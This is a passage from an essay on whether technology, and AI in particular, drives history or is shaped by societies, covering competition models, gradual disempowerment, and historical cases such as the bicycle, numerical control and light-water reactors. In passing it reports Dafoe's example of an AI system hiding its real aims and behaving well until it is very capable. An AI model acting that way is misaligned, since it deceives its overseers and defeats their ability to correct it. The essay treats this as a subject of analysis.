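t = ln 99 / ln(1 + s)

- With a small advantage, s = 0.05, this takes about 94 years.
- With a large advantage, s = 0.5, it takes about 11 years.

Two people can both believe that competition forces adoption and still disagree about whether a refusal is worth attempting, because they can disagree about how quickly it does so. A refusal could outlast everyone who voted for it if the pressure builds slowly, but would collapse within two or three parliamentary terms if it builds fast. People who expect AI to transform economies and armies usually assume something like the fast case.

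The model doesn't explain how the first adopter appears. If nobody has the technology, the odds are zero, and they stay at zero whatever s is. Similarly, Dafoe's mechanism explains how a technology spreads once somebody uses it, but not why anyone built it. People often build things because they expect an advantage, but then their expectation, rather than the advantage itself, explains why they build. Governments that agreed not to build superintelligence would be trying to keep the number of adopters at zero, before anyone had an advantage to defend.

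The model also treats the holdouts as passive, although they can punish adopters with fines, sanctions or worse. When s is 0.5, a penalty that cuts the adopters' odds by more than a third each year makes their share of the population shrink. Since the holdouts impose the penalty, it will probably weaken as their numbers fall. Suppose it cuts the odds by a fraction equal to half the holdouts' share of the population. Then adoption declines if adopters make up less than a third of the population and spreads if they make up more. The same technology could therefore vanish or take over depending on how many people had adopted it before the penalties began, so a treaty with real sanctions has the best chance of working if it comes early.

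Harm to the adopter reduces s directly, at least if it comes soon. If it comes late, an adopter can drive its rivals out of business before the harm reaches it. The catastrophe argument describes an extreme case, in which a company or country gains from every step towards superintelligence except the last, which kills everyone, including its own people.

### "If it can happen, it will"

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, extended the argument from competition to the autonomy claim. He wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understands the threat and is "in deadly fear of it". He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

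Vinge's remark about competitive advantage is a good argument against a ban by one country. But he imagined all governments being afraid at once. If they all enforced a ban, anyone who continued the work would have to be a private group or a government that cheated. Competitive advantage would give them a motive, but it wouldn't supply the chips and electricity or hide them from inspectors. Vinge needed a separate argument that nobody could police the work.

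He came closer when he listed the routes to superhuman intelligence, which included computer networks, closer links between people and computers, and biology. He observed that developers working on better interfaces often don't recognise their work as progress towards it. If the danger builds up through thousands of small, useful improvements, it is hard to say which ones a law should forbid, though a law could still draw a somewhat arbitrary line, as speed limits do.

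Vinge also used competition to argue that superhuman machines would be dangerous. He thought that any rules strict enough to restrain such a machine would make it less capable than an unrestrained one, so rivals would favour the more dangerous version. This argument supports the conditional premise with a prediction about what people would choose, and the prediction would fail wherever restraint made a product better. Dafoe thinks restraint often does make today's AI assistants better, because customers don't want one that ignores instructions.

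Vinge wrote that small things can trigger an avalanche, and that people can still set the initial conditions and make the outcome less hostile to them. So although he made the autonomy claim, he did not make a strong impact claim.

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is more careful. It states that people will eventually develop whatever is possible, "provided that scientific and technological development efforts do not cease", in the wording of *Technological completion conjecture*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. This condition could cover efforts towards each particular capability or only research in general. On the first reading, the conjecture is only that people who never stop working on something possible will eventually develop it, which even the strongest supporter of a ban could accept. On the second, no ban on a single technology could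 last for ever while research in general continued.

Competition is a natural reason to believe the stronger version, because a single defector can break a ban and there is unlimited time for one to appear. But a ban that is certain to fail eventually could still protect everyone now alive. If a worldwide ban has a 1% chance of failing each year, it has about a 61% chance of lasting 50 years, a 37% chance of lasting a century, and under a 1% chance of lasting 500 years.

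Even "eventually" depends on the yearly risk not falling too quickly. If the risk starts at 1% and better inspection makes each year's risk 5% smaller than the last, the ban has about an 82% chance of lasting for ever. The risk could also rise, because cheaper training means more potential defectors. Dafoe cited an estimate to 80,000 Hours that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years, from $100 million today to $1 million in four years. But Bostrom himself writes in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), one of the papers in which he proposed the conjecture, that the growing scale of human organisation has created "new opportunities for coordination and action".

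### Changing the order of inventions

Someone who thinks that all dangerous technologies will eventually arrive may still hope to change which arrive first. This is the idea behind differential technological development, a principle that the encyclopedia article *Nick Bostrom* credits to him. It appeals to people who take competition seriously because a laboratory can start work on a protective technology without its rivals' agreement.

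Dafoe gives three kinds of example. The first is a safety device for a dangerous machine, such as the seatbelt, which people could in principle have invented before the car. The second is a countermeasure, such as a vaccine developed before the disease arrives. The third is a substitute, such as the renewable energy in Drago's example.

He thinks the idea is very important but has serious doubts about it. To use it, a person has to identify two technically feasible paths and work out which leads to a better world. Even the next workable step in a technology is hard to identify, and anyone who can do it reliably could make a fortune. Predicting the further consequences is harder still, because each path leads to other inventions that nobody has thought of yet. These doubts give more reason to ask, as Cremer and Kemp do, why this should be easier than a ban. An early start wasn't enough for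 the seatbelt either, since many drivers ignored it until the law made them wear it.

Competition can also cancel out the effect of safety researchers' work. Researchers worried about the long-term dangers of AI helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. This method made AI assistants much more useful. Dafoe suggests that if these researchers had done nothing, companies might have developed something similar a couple of years later, because they needed it to sell their products. In that case, the researchers made the method available a couple of years sooner and may have sped up AI in general, which some of them didn't want.

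He concludes that people should look for safety work that the market wouldn't pay for in time. His example is deception. A system that hides its real aims might behave well as a product until it was very capable, so no customer would have complained before then. He also shares Hughes's view that choices matter more early, before a large investment gathers momentum. He places great weight on coordination between countries, arguing that if humanity could coordinate, it could make do with AI that was only partly reliable by using it only where that was safe.

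Someone who believed the autonomy claim could not have that hope. Dafoe objects on practical grounds that critics of determinism give reformers "a naive model of what's possible" and so encourage them to push where the system will resist just as hard.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Competition is also the basis of a catastrophe argument without a rogue superintelligence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their future through a long series of ordinary decisions to use AI instead of a person. This could happen even if every AI system did just what its owner asked.

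Like Keller, they think governments look after people partly because governments need them, and they extend the point to economies and cultures. People have some influence because they vote, strike and choose what to buy, but they have more because these systems can't run without them. Companies need workers and customers, and even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. If machines can do all these jobs better and more cheaply, most of that influence disappears.

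Competition drives each step. A company that insists on human oversight of every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a state that relies on human officers and planners falls behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues write that those who resist these pressures "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". In this application of Dafoe's theory to AI, the important decision is whether to use a technology rather than whether to build it, and no single laboratory or committee chooses the outcome.

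In the milder of two possible outcomes, people stay rich but have less and less influence. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford food and housing. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified projection, inspired by the work of the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise for a time and then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, people might feel well off for most of the period in which they could still change course.

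Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who noticed this happening would struggle to stop it, because the usual remedies would be weakening at the same time. Voters might ask the state to protect them from the market, but companies enriched by AI would spend money on lobbying and on changing public opinion. If the state paid everyone an income, people would depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes. Revolt would also be harder, because an automated security service could predict unrest and suppress it early, and would have no human officers to refuse an order.

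Kulveit and colleagues don't claim that any of this must happen. They propose measuring how much influence people are losing, for example by tracking the share of large corporate decisions that AI systems make, and they suggest ways to strengthen human control. They also say that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. So they are forecasting how people will choose under pressure, and making a fairly strong claim about the impact, which is that people who are no longer needed will eventually lose their power.

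### Would people put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse. Lost wages lead to lost political influence, which leads to worse laws and further losses. He thinks a realistic scenario would also include feedback in the other direction, because people who lose their jobs and political influence get angry and organise. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising than the Luddites were.

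Jedlička also doubts that the process would be the same everywhere. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over companies, so AI could spread at different speeds and with different results. Fear of what is coming might change politics before the technology arrives. He calls this a "social singularity", a break in society caused by people's expectations of superhuman AI. Such a break could speed the technology up or stop it.

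He is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about conflict. But they give reasons why resistance might fail rather than assuming that nobody resists, and his examples don't do much to refute those reasons. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, and the power loom spread anyway. There is good historical reason to expect a fight over AI, but much less to expect the people who resist it to win. He also expects the new industry's workers and suppliers to form a bloc that defends it, which would be another feedback that favors adoption. Regional differences may not last either, if the countries that hold back fall behind the others, as Japan did.

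The disempowerment argument is weakest on timing. An automated security service can suppress a revolt only once somebody has built it and soldiers and police have become unnecessary. Until then, people keep most of the power they have now. They can strike while employers need them and vote for parties that would restrict AI. So the outcome depends heavily on whether people become alarmed before or after they lose the means to act. A long period of rising wages would make a late alarm more likely, while early and visible job losses would make it less likely. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for years before unrest suddenly broke out, and that humanity could still lose control for good.

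### Who can change the terms of competition

A single competitor usually can't change the terms of competition, but whoever makes the rules for all the competitors often can. A British mill owner in 1830 who refused to employ small children had higher costs than his rivals. In 1833 Parliament barred children under nine from most textile mills and appointed inspectors. The mills still competed as hard as before in other ways, but his refusal no longer put him at a disadvantage to other British mills that obeyed the law.

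Competition between companies to replace people with AI also depends on rules. Kulveit and colleagues point out that employers of human workers face minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, while AI systems carry few equivalent costs. Suppose a worker costs $50,000 in wages and another $10,000 in taxes and compliance, and an AI system does the same job for $55,000. The company saves $5,000 by automating, but only because the law treats the two differently. With the same $10,000 charge on the AI system, the worker would be cheaper. But if the AI system cost $5,000, it would still be cheaper with that charge, and only a much heavier tax or a ban would save the job. Institutions can easily reverse a small cost advantage, but reversing a very large one requires drastic measures that are harder to pass and more tempting to evade.

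No parliament makes laws for all states. A government that taxes or bans AI at home can't stop a rival from using it, and may reasonably fear the result. No state can end this competition alone, but states can limit it together, as they have tried to do with some weapons. They have to monitor one another and punish cheating themselves, which makes failure more likely but not certain. Military competition is therefore much closer to an outside force than commercial competition is, at least for a country deciding alone.

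So competition doesn't establish the autonomy claim, but it does support a forecast that societies will probably adopt AI. The forecast is stronger when adoption brings a larger advantage and when it is easier to cheat on limits unnoticed. Anyone who calls AI inevitable also has to explain why competitors couldn't agree to binding limits.

People might also choose to live with the competition rather than accept the means of ending it. An authority that could stop AI development everywhere would also have great power over other matters, and Kulveit and colleagues already worry about citizens who rely on the state to protect them from everything else. A government that rejected a worldwide halt for this reason would be making a choice, perhaps a sensible one, even if it told voters that competition had left it no alternative.

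## The view that societies shape their technologies

People have to decide how a machine will be designed before competition can push anyone into using it. STS scholars have spent decades reconstructing such decisions. They argue that interests, institutions and beliefs help determine which technologies people build and in what form, a position often called social shaping. They support it mostly with case histories, looking for designs that could have won and asking why they lost.

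### What the bicycle was for

In the 1870s the standard bicycle was the high-wheeler, or penny-farthing, whose rider sat above an enormous front wheel and could easily pitch over it. In *The social construction of facts and artefacts* (1984), Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker drew on the bicycle's history to argue against the kind of hindsight that treats the high-wheeler as a crude attempt at the modern bicycle. People at the time didn't know what a bicycle was supposed to become, and they disagreed about what it was for.

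Pinch and Bijker start with "relevant social groups", sets of people who attach the same meaning to a machine. For the high-wheeled bicycle, *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists its makers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and "anti-cyclists", who objected to bicycles altogether. Young men liked the high-wheeler because it was fast and dangerous. The same features made it nearly useless to a woman in a long skirt or anyone afraid of falling. Pinch and Bijker call this interpretive flexibility. Each group had its own problems with the machine, so designers built different machines depending on which group they listened to.

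Pinch and Bijker call it closure when the arguments end and one design becomes standard. According to *The Social Construction of Technology*, designers stop because the relevant groups accept that the design works for them, not because it works "in some objective sense". Sometimes a manufacturer advertises that the problem is solved, or people find that a design solves a different problem from the one its inventor had in mind. John Dunlop offered the air-filled tyre as a cure for vibration. Few people liked it, since it was ugly and awkward to engineer, and racing cyclists didn't mind vibration. But the tyre turned out to be faster, and that won the racers over, according to *The Social Construction*, a set of course notes from the University of Missouri–St. Louis. By 1898 people took the air tyre and the diamond-shaped frame for granted.

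The story shows that no single standard made the modern bicycle's success inevitable. But the tyre succeeded partly because it was faster. Cyclists decided that speed mattered, but how fast each tyre went depended on physics, which limits what any group can get from a machine.

### Two ways to automate a lathe

In *Social choice in machine design*, the historian David Noble (1979) asked why American industry developed one of two methods for automating machine tools and dropped the other. Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal into parts. Skilled machinists traditionally guided them by hand, and engineers found both methods of automating the work after the Second World War.

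In record-playback, which General Electric and a few smaller firms developed in 1946 and 1947, a machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded its movements on magnetic tape. Playing back the tape produced identical parts. In numerical control, a programmer worked from the engineering drawing, described the shape mathematically, and converted that description into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions for the machine, so no machinist had to make the part first.

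Record-playback seemed well suited to small workshops because it needed no programmers or computers. But the US Air Force wanted complicated parts for fast aircraft, and between 1949 and 1959 it spent at least $62 million on numerical control. In 1955, when the only complete numerically controlled machine was in a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the Air Force agreed to pay for more than a hundred in its contractors' factories. It also promoted a programming language, APT, that could handle very complex shapes but required large computers and highly trained staff. APT became the industry standard. Noble argues that this held back simpler languages for a decade and put the technology out of reach of most small firms.

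Noble grants that numerical control had technical advantages. Record-playback could not make some of the parts the Air Force wanted, and managers expected numerical control to save more on labour and templates. But he puts most weight on who would control the work. Machinists could set their own pace because only they knew how to run the machines, and record-playback left that knowledge with them. One person who saw record-playback demonstrated asked for "something that will do what we say, not what we do". An engineer who had worked on both systems told Noble that numerical control put the process firmly in the hands of management, "and why shouldn't we have it?" General Electric had secretly begun its automation project soon after the biggest strike in its history.

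### Was it the machinists or the geometry?

Noble's critics think he underrates the technical reasons for choosing numerical control over record-playback. In *Continuous Path*, a thesis on automation in British industry, Hamilton (1997) points out that a skilled machinist could manage at most three directions of movement at once, so a recording of the machinist's work had the same limit, while numerical control did not. Record-playback also copied the machinist's mistakes.

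Hamilton's British evidence is a useful check because British firms didn't have to use APT. Of the four that developed automatic controls in the 1950s, three chose numerical control, and the one record-playback project never got beyond research. Ferranti, the leading firm, began its project because it was short of skilled machinists. This suggests that numerical control appealed to firms even without the Air Force's rules. But the British evidence is not independent of the American case, since British firms were responding to enthusiastic reports from America, and two of Ferranti's engineers had visited MIT before the firm began its project.

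Hamilton also cites a 1963 survey of 17 British installations, in which numerical control cut machine time by more than half on average and costs by more than 40%. However, the survey compared numerical control with conventional methods, so it doesn't show how a well-funded record-playback system would have performed. Noble complains that hardly anyone paid to find out.

Other historians thought Noble had overstated a good case. *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in the journal Technology and Culture, reports that the labour historian David Brody accused him of dogmatism when he expanded the study into a book, and that Merritt Roe Smith, who praised the research, thought he had disregarded economic explanations. The head of a toolmaking company wrote to The New York Review of Books in 1984 that small workshops had embraced numerical control and that it worked only under an experienced machinist.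 The reviewer, James Fallows, replied by citing a survey that found 60% of the machines in plants with more than a hundred employees. But Fallows also found Noble unpersuasive in implying that automation almost inevitably deskills workers.

The Air Force's role is easier to establish than the managers' motives. The Air Force created the market, set the requirements, and allowed contractors to recover their costs. Machinists' pay and independence may also have mattered, but a manager who wanted to make complicated aircraft parts had reason to prefer numerical control even if the machinists were perfectly obedient. Both explanations give human decisions a large part in the result, but they differ over whether military planners or factory managers were decisive.

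### The same machines in Norway

Noble didn't think that managers' intentions determined what happened on the shop floor. Managers had hoped that unskilled workers could press a button and let numerically controlled machines run. But tools wore down, castings varied and programs contained mistakes, so firms still needed people who understood metal. Operators also kept setting their own pace, and in some shops Noble found the cutting-speed dials all set to 70 or 80% of the programmed speed.

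Noble's comparison of two factories bears directly on the impact claim. General Electric's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, and a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, had similar numbers of workers, similar products and the same types of computer-controlled machine tool. At Lynn the company didn't let operators edit the programs, and it often locked the controls. At Kongsberg operators routinely rewrote the programs to suit themselves, and a programmer told Noble that "the operator knows best". The local union had a "data shop steward", whose job was to check every new computer system, before managers installed it, for features that would let them monitor workers.

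Noble says Kongsberg was unusual even for Norway, with a powerful union and helpful laws. Two factories can't show how often such an arrangement would work, but they are enough to refute the claim that computer-controlled machine tools necessarily take control away from their operators.

Forecasts of the technology's spread were also inaccurate. Hamilton, drawing on Noble's research, reports that forecasters in the late 1950s predicted that 75% of American machine tools would be numerically controlled within twenty years. The actual figure was under 2%. Computer-controlled machine tools did eventually become standard in industry, however, so the forecasters were right about the direction of change, which makes the case harder to use against the autonomy claim.

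### How an early choice hardens

Some choices become hard to reverse even if nobody would make them again. Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons that sustain the reaction. Cowan (1990) argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that engineers considered this design inferior to others, and that it came to dominate largely because it was adopted early and developed heavily. The US Navy had chosen it for submarines, where a compact reactor matters more than cheap electricity. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, gas-cooled reactors had at first seemed more likely to dominate civilian power.

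Cowan's explanation is increasing returns, meaning that a technology improves as people use it. Some invented numbers show how this could lock in a worse design. Suppose that the cost of a plant falls by 20% each time the number built doubles. The first light-water plant costs 120 and the first plant of a rival design costs 100. After 16 light-water plants, the cost is

120 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 49

The rival would always be cheaper at the same level of experience. But a buyer today would pay 100 for the rival and 49 for the established technology, and someone would have to pay for nine rival plants before the tenth cost less than 49. No single electricity company has a reason to do that, although a government might.

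The US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) gives a simpler reason for light water's success in America. The government's nuclear agency tried several other designs in experiments and demonstration plants, and light water proved the most economical and reliable. This is evidence against the view that officials never gave the alternatives a chance. But the Navy had already spent years improving light water, so it was likely to do well in such a test, and the result doesn't show which design would have been best with equal effort behind each. *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) says that light water blocked designs that were both safer and cheaper. Cowan's argument doesn't require that claim, and nobody built enough of those designs to know whether it is true.

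Dafoe is sceptical of such stories in general. He told 80,000 Hours that people probably exaggerate how much early choices matter, and that the path a technology took was often the most practical one. Even if America had invested early in electric cars, for example, batteries might have held them back for decades.

Thomas Hughes applied his idea of technological momentum to large systems, which include companies, laws, training courses and people whose careers depend on the technology, as well as machines. His early example was the German chemical industry, which had learned to make fertiliser using very high-pressure processes. After the First World War it had expert staff and costly equipment in need of new work, so it turned to making petrol from coal. The project was expensive, and by 1933 the company behind it was seeking support from the Nazi government. Each step made the next more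 attractive without making it inevitable.

The British scholar David Collingridge observed in 1980 that a system is easiest to steer in its early years, when people know least about what it will do. *Momentum*, an essay on Hughes's concept, notes that Western governments usually regulated large technical systems only after they had grown, partly because no official could predict the effects of so many private decisions.

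A technology can also lose momentum. American utilities bought nearly all their reactors between 1963 and 1975, then stopped ordering them. Light water had become the dominant reactor design, but that didn't secure nuclear power's future against competition from coal and gas.

### Tools for workers or replacements for them

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson apply a similar argument to AI in their book *Power and Progress* (2023). They say that new technology can take over tasks that people do, or can make people better at their tasks and create new ones. Both can raise output per worker, but wages depend more on how much an employer gains by hiring one more worker. Acemoglu and Johnson illustrate this with an old joke about a factory that employs only a man and a dog. The man feeds the dog, and the dog keeps the man away from the machines. Output per worker is enormous, but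 the factory has no reason to hire anybody else.

They think that companies have focused too much on replacing workers, often for small gains. A self-checkout till, for example, replaces a cashier mainly by having the customer do the work. They blame this partly on the ambition to build machines that match people, and partly on American taxes, which are much higher on wages than on equipment and software. Governments could change the taxes, fund research into tools that assist workers, and give workers more say over what their employers install. Mechanize's founders reply that full automation will outcompete tools that assist workers.

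Record-playback is almost exactly the sort of technology Acemoglu and Johnson want, since it made a machinist's skill more productive and left the machinist in charge. But AI is a harder case than machine tools. Record-playback and numerical control were different systems, and a factory couldn't easily use one as the other. The same language model that helps a programmer today may do the programmer's whole job next year. Funding AI that assists workers may therefore speed up the development of AI that replaces them. As a system becomes more general, whether it assists or replaces workers depends less on the people who design it and more on the people who decide how to use it.

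In 2024 Acemoglu also estimated that AI would raise the economy's overall productivity by no more than about 0.7% in ten years. He based this on early studies of which tasks AI could profitably perform. The estimate looks too low because AI systems can now do many tasks that those studies left out, but the argument about direction doesn't depend on it. If AI can do more, the difference between using it to assist people and using it to replace them matters more.

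### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that much of society's choice about AI lies in how people adopt it. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) explicitly rejects technological determinism, especially the idea that AI will decide its own future. By "normal" they mean that people can keep control of AI with familiar kinds of institutions, and that its largest effects will take decades. The word doesn't mean unimportant, since they also count electricity as a normal technology.

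Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish several stages that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations restructure to get the benefit. The last stage is usually slow. When factory owners first bought electric motors, they put them where the steam engine had been. The large gains came decades later, when owners redesigned their factories so that each machine had its own motor. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, particularly where mistakes are dangerous and regulators demand evidence of safety.

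They also expect people to keep control by limiting what AI systems may do, checking their work and building defences against misuse. They think a company that deploys badly controlled AI will often suffer for it, as some makers of self-driving cars did after accidents. This is a reply to the argument that competition always rewards the least careful companies, though it works only if the harm is visible and falls on the company that caused it.

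Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with Daniel Kokotajlo and others behind the *AI 2027* scenario. The two groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a strong form of AGI, and that such a system would not be normal if someone built and deployed it in the near future. So at least part of their disagreement is about what AI will be able to do and when. Someone who is sure that superintelligence is a few years away can accept much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about electricity and still reject their conclusion.

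AI has advanced very quickly since their essay appeared, most of all in mathematics and programming. That alone doesn't refute their argument, because they distinguish what a system can do from what people use it for. A hospital or a court may take years to adopt a system that is already good enough. But the delays are shortest inside the AI companies, whose engineers can use a new model as soon as it works, without a regulator's permission. If AI speeds up AI research there, capability could grow a great deal before most of the economy has adapted to the previous generation of models. Slow adoption elsewhere would then give society less time to adjust than the history of electricity suggests.

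Narayanan and Kapoor's rejection of determinism also has limits. They oppose policies that try to keep powerful models in a few hands, partly because they expect these to be nearly impossible to enforce once the knowledge is widespread and training gets cheaper. This is a forecast about enforcement, not the autonomy claim, but it resembles what some determinists say about invention. Their confidence in human choice mostly concerns what people will do with AI after it exists.

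### What close-up studies miss

Like Dafoe, Thomas Misa, another contributor to *Does Technology Drive History?*, thought that historians find so much choice partly because they study machines up close. He recommended studying the level between close-up histories and long-run trends, where banks, professional societies and standards bodies connect single firms to the wider economy. For example, a military buyer and an industry committee made APT hard to avoid, though no individual workshop chose it and no law of technology required it.

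Dafoe thinks the preference for close-up work has damaged the field. He says that sociologists of technology used good tools well to reconstruct decisions, but dismissed questions those tools couldn't answer. When he began his doctorate in a department known for this approach, he wanted to explain long-run trends, and his teachers told him that this was technological determinism, which nobody serious believed. His example of what they missed comes from Hughes's work on electricity. Britain kept many small local power systems, which suited its preference for local government, until the cost became excessive and it built a national grid. Whether a historian finds society shaping technology or economics shaping society depends on whether the history stops before the grid or starts with it.

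As with Kurzweil's curves, however, long-run patterns don't prove that nobody could have changed them. The number of weddings in a country may hardly vary from year to year, although every couple makes its own decision. A government could still change the number by raising the minimum marriage age. A smooth trend in technology may show only that ordinary disagreements among engineers cancel out.

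In a 1993 essay, the political theorist Langdon Winner criticised Pinch and Bijker for explaining in detail where technologies come from while paying little attention to what technologies do to people. Their method also begins with the groups that took part in the argument over a technology, so it can overlook people who had no voice and options that powerful people did not allow to be considered. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, which comes from the same tradition, also questions whether the method deals adequately with conflicts among groups and calls for more attention to the wider society.

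Pinch and Ronald Kline later answered part of the objection in a study of cars in the rural United States. Some farmers at first attacked the car as a "devil wagon", but others jacked it up and used its engine to drive farm machinery. Users could therefore reshape a technology after it left the factory. But this doesn't address the consequences Winner cared about most, which users can't easily undo. He argued, for instance, that nuclear power needs central control and strict security, whereas wind and solar power can be run locally. If he is right, a society that chooses nuclear power also commits itself to some political arrangements.

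Given Winner's point, one can accept that societies shape their technologies and still make a limited claim about technology's impact. People choose a design, and the design then constrains them. MIRI's claim about superintelligence built with present methods has the same form. The Kongsberg factory doesn't refute MIRI's claim, because a milling machine can't stop an operator from rewriting its program.

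### Choosing the form and choosing the capability

The STS cases count most strongly against the broad form of the impact claim, because Lynn and Kongsberg had the same machines but different results. The cases also count against the autonomy claim if it means that each technology has only one possible form, because bicycles, reactors and automatic lathes each had more than one workable design.

But someone who holds the autonomy claim about AI can accept that societies choose the form a technology takes. They can grant that chance, money and politics decided between two ways of automating a lathe, because both would have automated it. If the Navy had preferred another reactor, there would still have been nuclear power. Different decisions might likewise have given us AI that ran on other chips, learned by other methods or came from public laboratories, and all of these could have led to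 superintelligence. In the STS cases, people chose between two versions of a useful capability, and none of the cases shows them rejecting every version.

How much this matters depends on how finely we describe the capability. "AI that can design a medicine" and "AI that pursues its own goals across the whole economy" might count as two forms of one technology or as two technologies. If researchers can build the first without the second, opponents of superintelligence only need society to choose which form to build. But they would have to stop the capability itself if every route to very capable AI produces the second.

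## Whether inventions and technical trends would come anyway

Different people often make the same discovery independently, and this is the best historical evidence that a capability will arrive by one route or another. In 1611, for example, Galileo in Italy, Scheiner in Germany, Fabricius in Holland and Harriot in England all discovered sunspots. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 such cases and concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place. Mechanize's founders rely on the same kind of evidence.

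### How often it happens

According to *Progression of the Inevitable*, the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas found their cases in scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks. They counted only discoveries with several discoverers, so their list can't show how common multiple discovery is. Robert Merton, another sociologist, studied 264 cases in 1961 and made a bolder claim, that all discoveries are in principle multiple. In a passage that *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes, he calls discoveries with only one discoverer "the residual cases, requiring special explanation". One such explanation is that scientists usually drop a problem when they hear that someone else has solved it. That is reasonable, but it makes Merton's claim hard to test, because it lets him explain away any discovery with only one discoverer.

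Some of the discoveries counted as simultaneous also match only loosely. *Simultaneous Invention* quotes Ogburn and Thomas as saying that four people independently formulated the law of conservation of energy in 1847. In *Energy Conservation as an Example of Simultaneous Discovery* (1959), the historian Thomas Kuhn compared the writings of these and other pioneers and found that they had said quite different things. Later physicists saw a single law in their work. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) points out that the same authors sometimes publish several papers that together make up a single breakthrough, which can lead researchers to count one team as several.

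To find out how common multiple discovery is, researchers have to start from all discoveries in a field. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews several attempts:

- In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk for a whole project was about 2.5%.
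- In structural biology, where teams register nearly every protein model before publishing it, about 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer.
- Between 1998 and 2014 the US patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first. Such decisions take a few years, so Clancy compares them with some 6.3 million successful applications from 1996 to 2012. That is about 0.02%.

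These rates are low. If an idea has a 2 to 3% chance of rediscovery each year and its discoverer drops it, there is a 54 to 67% chance that nobody else will find it within twenty years. But important ideas attract more people. The most popular group of proteins drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. If an important idea has a 10% chance of rediscovery each year, the chance that nobody else finds it within twenty years falls to 12%.

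*How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter, 2025) covers only important inventions, about 190 from 1800 to 1970, taken from a Wikipedia timeline. In 105 cases, at least two people had described a workable version, seriously tried to build one, or succeeded. In 72 cases, or 38%, at least two people succeeded or came close. Potter's standard for a match was fairly generous. He counted the transistor because Julius Lilienfeld had patented a similar idea in 1926, although Lilienfeld almost certainly couldn't have built one with the materials of the time. But Potter tried to leave out copies, so he didn't count Thomas Hancock's vulcanised rubber, because Hancock had studied a sample of Charles Goodyear's.

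Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, points out that ideas in AI spread within months because researchers post their papers online. A team may therefore hear about a rival's result before it would have reached that result itself, so counting simultaneous discoveries in AI could understate how replaceable each team is. Many people already consider more capable AI important and are working on it, so Potter's figures are probably a better guide than the average patent. Those figures support the familiar claim by AI companies that if one of them stopped, another would carry on.

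### What a second inventor proves

A second inventor proves that the first wasn't necessary, but not that the invention would have come whatever societies chose, because a single decision might have stopped both inventors. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each ran a jet engine in the late 1930s. They had learned much the same physics, and both needed money from people who wanted faster aircraft. If the British and German governments had agreed to ban jet research and enforced the ban, both projects could have ended.

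Merton recognized this limit in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), where he writes that scientists who make the same discovery are responding to "much the same social and intellectual forces". He adds that historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many others tried and failed, so nobody knows how many researchers it takes to make a solution likely. He warns governments that want more discoveries that if funders tried to avoid waste by paying only one team per problem, a discovery could become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while. A government that wanted to prevent a discovery could use the same advice.

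Some simple arithmetic shows how much the number of attempts matters. Suppose many people work on a problem, each with a small and independent chance of solving it within ten years. If μ is the expected number of solvers, then

P(nobody solves it) ≈ e^(−μ)

- If μ is 3, only 5% of such problems remain unsolved after ten years, and at least two people solve 80% of them. History looks full of multiple discoveries.
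- If a joint refusal reduces μ to 0.3, 74% of the problems remain unsolved.

A historian who had seen only the first situation couldn't use its multiple discoveries to predict what would happen in the second. But a refusal that some people don't follow prevents less as time passes. At 0.3 expected solvers per problem per decade, μ is back to 3 after a century, and 95% of the problems have been solved.

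Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found that this formula, which Merton and the psychologist Dean Simonton both used, fits real discoveries badly. A few discoveries, including some in Simonton's collection of 1,434 cases, have far more discoverers than it predicts. This suggests that μ varies greatly from one discovery to another.

Li and colleagues also searched 12,564 influential papers for groups that had replaced the same earlier work, and concluded that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions. One of their examples is the structure of DNA, which they say Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed in 1953 independently of James Watson and Francis Crick, who published the same year. But Watson and Crick used Franklin's data, so this is a poor example of independence. Li and colleagues grant that funding, infrastructure and collaboration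 affect how and when breakthroughs happen.

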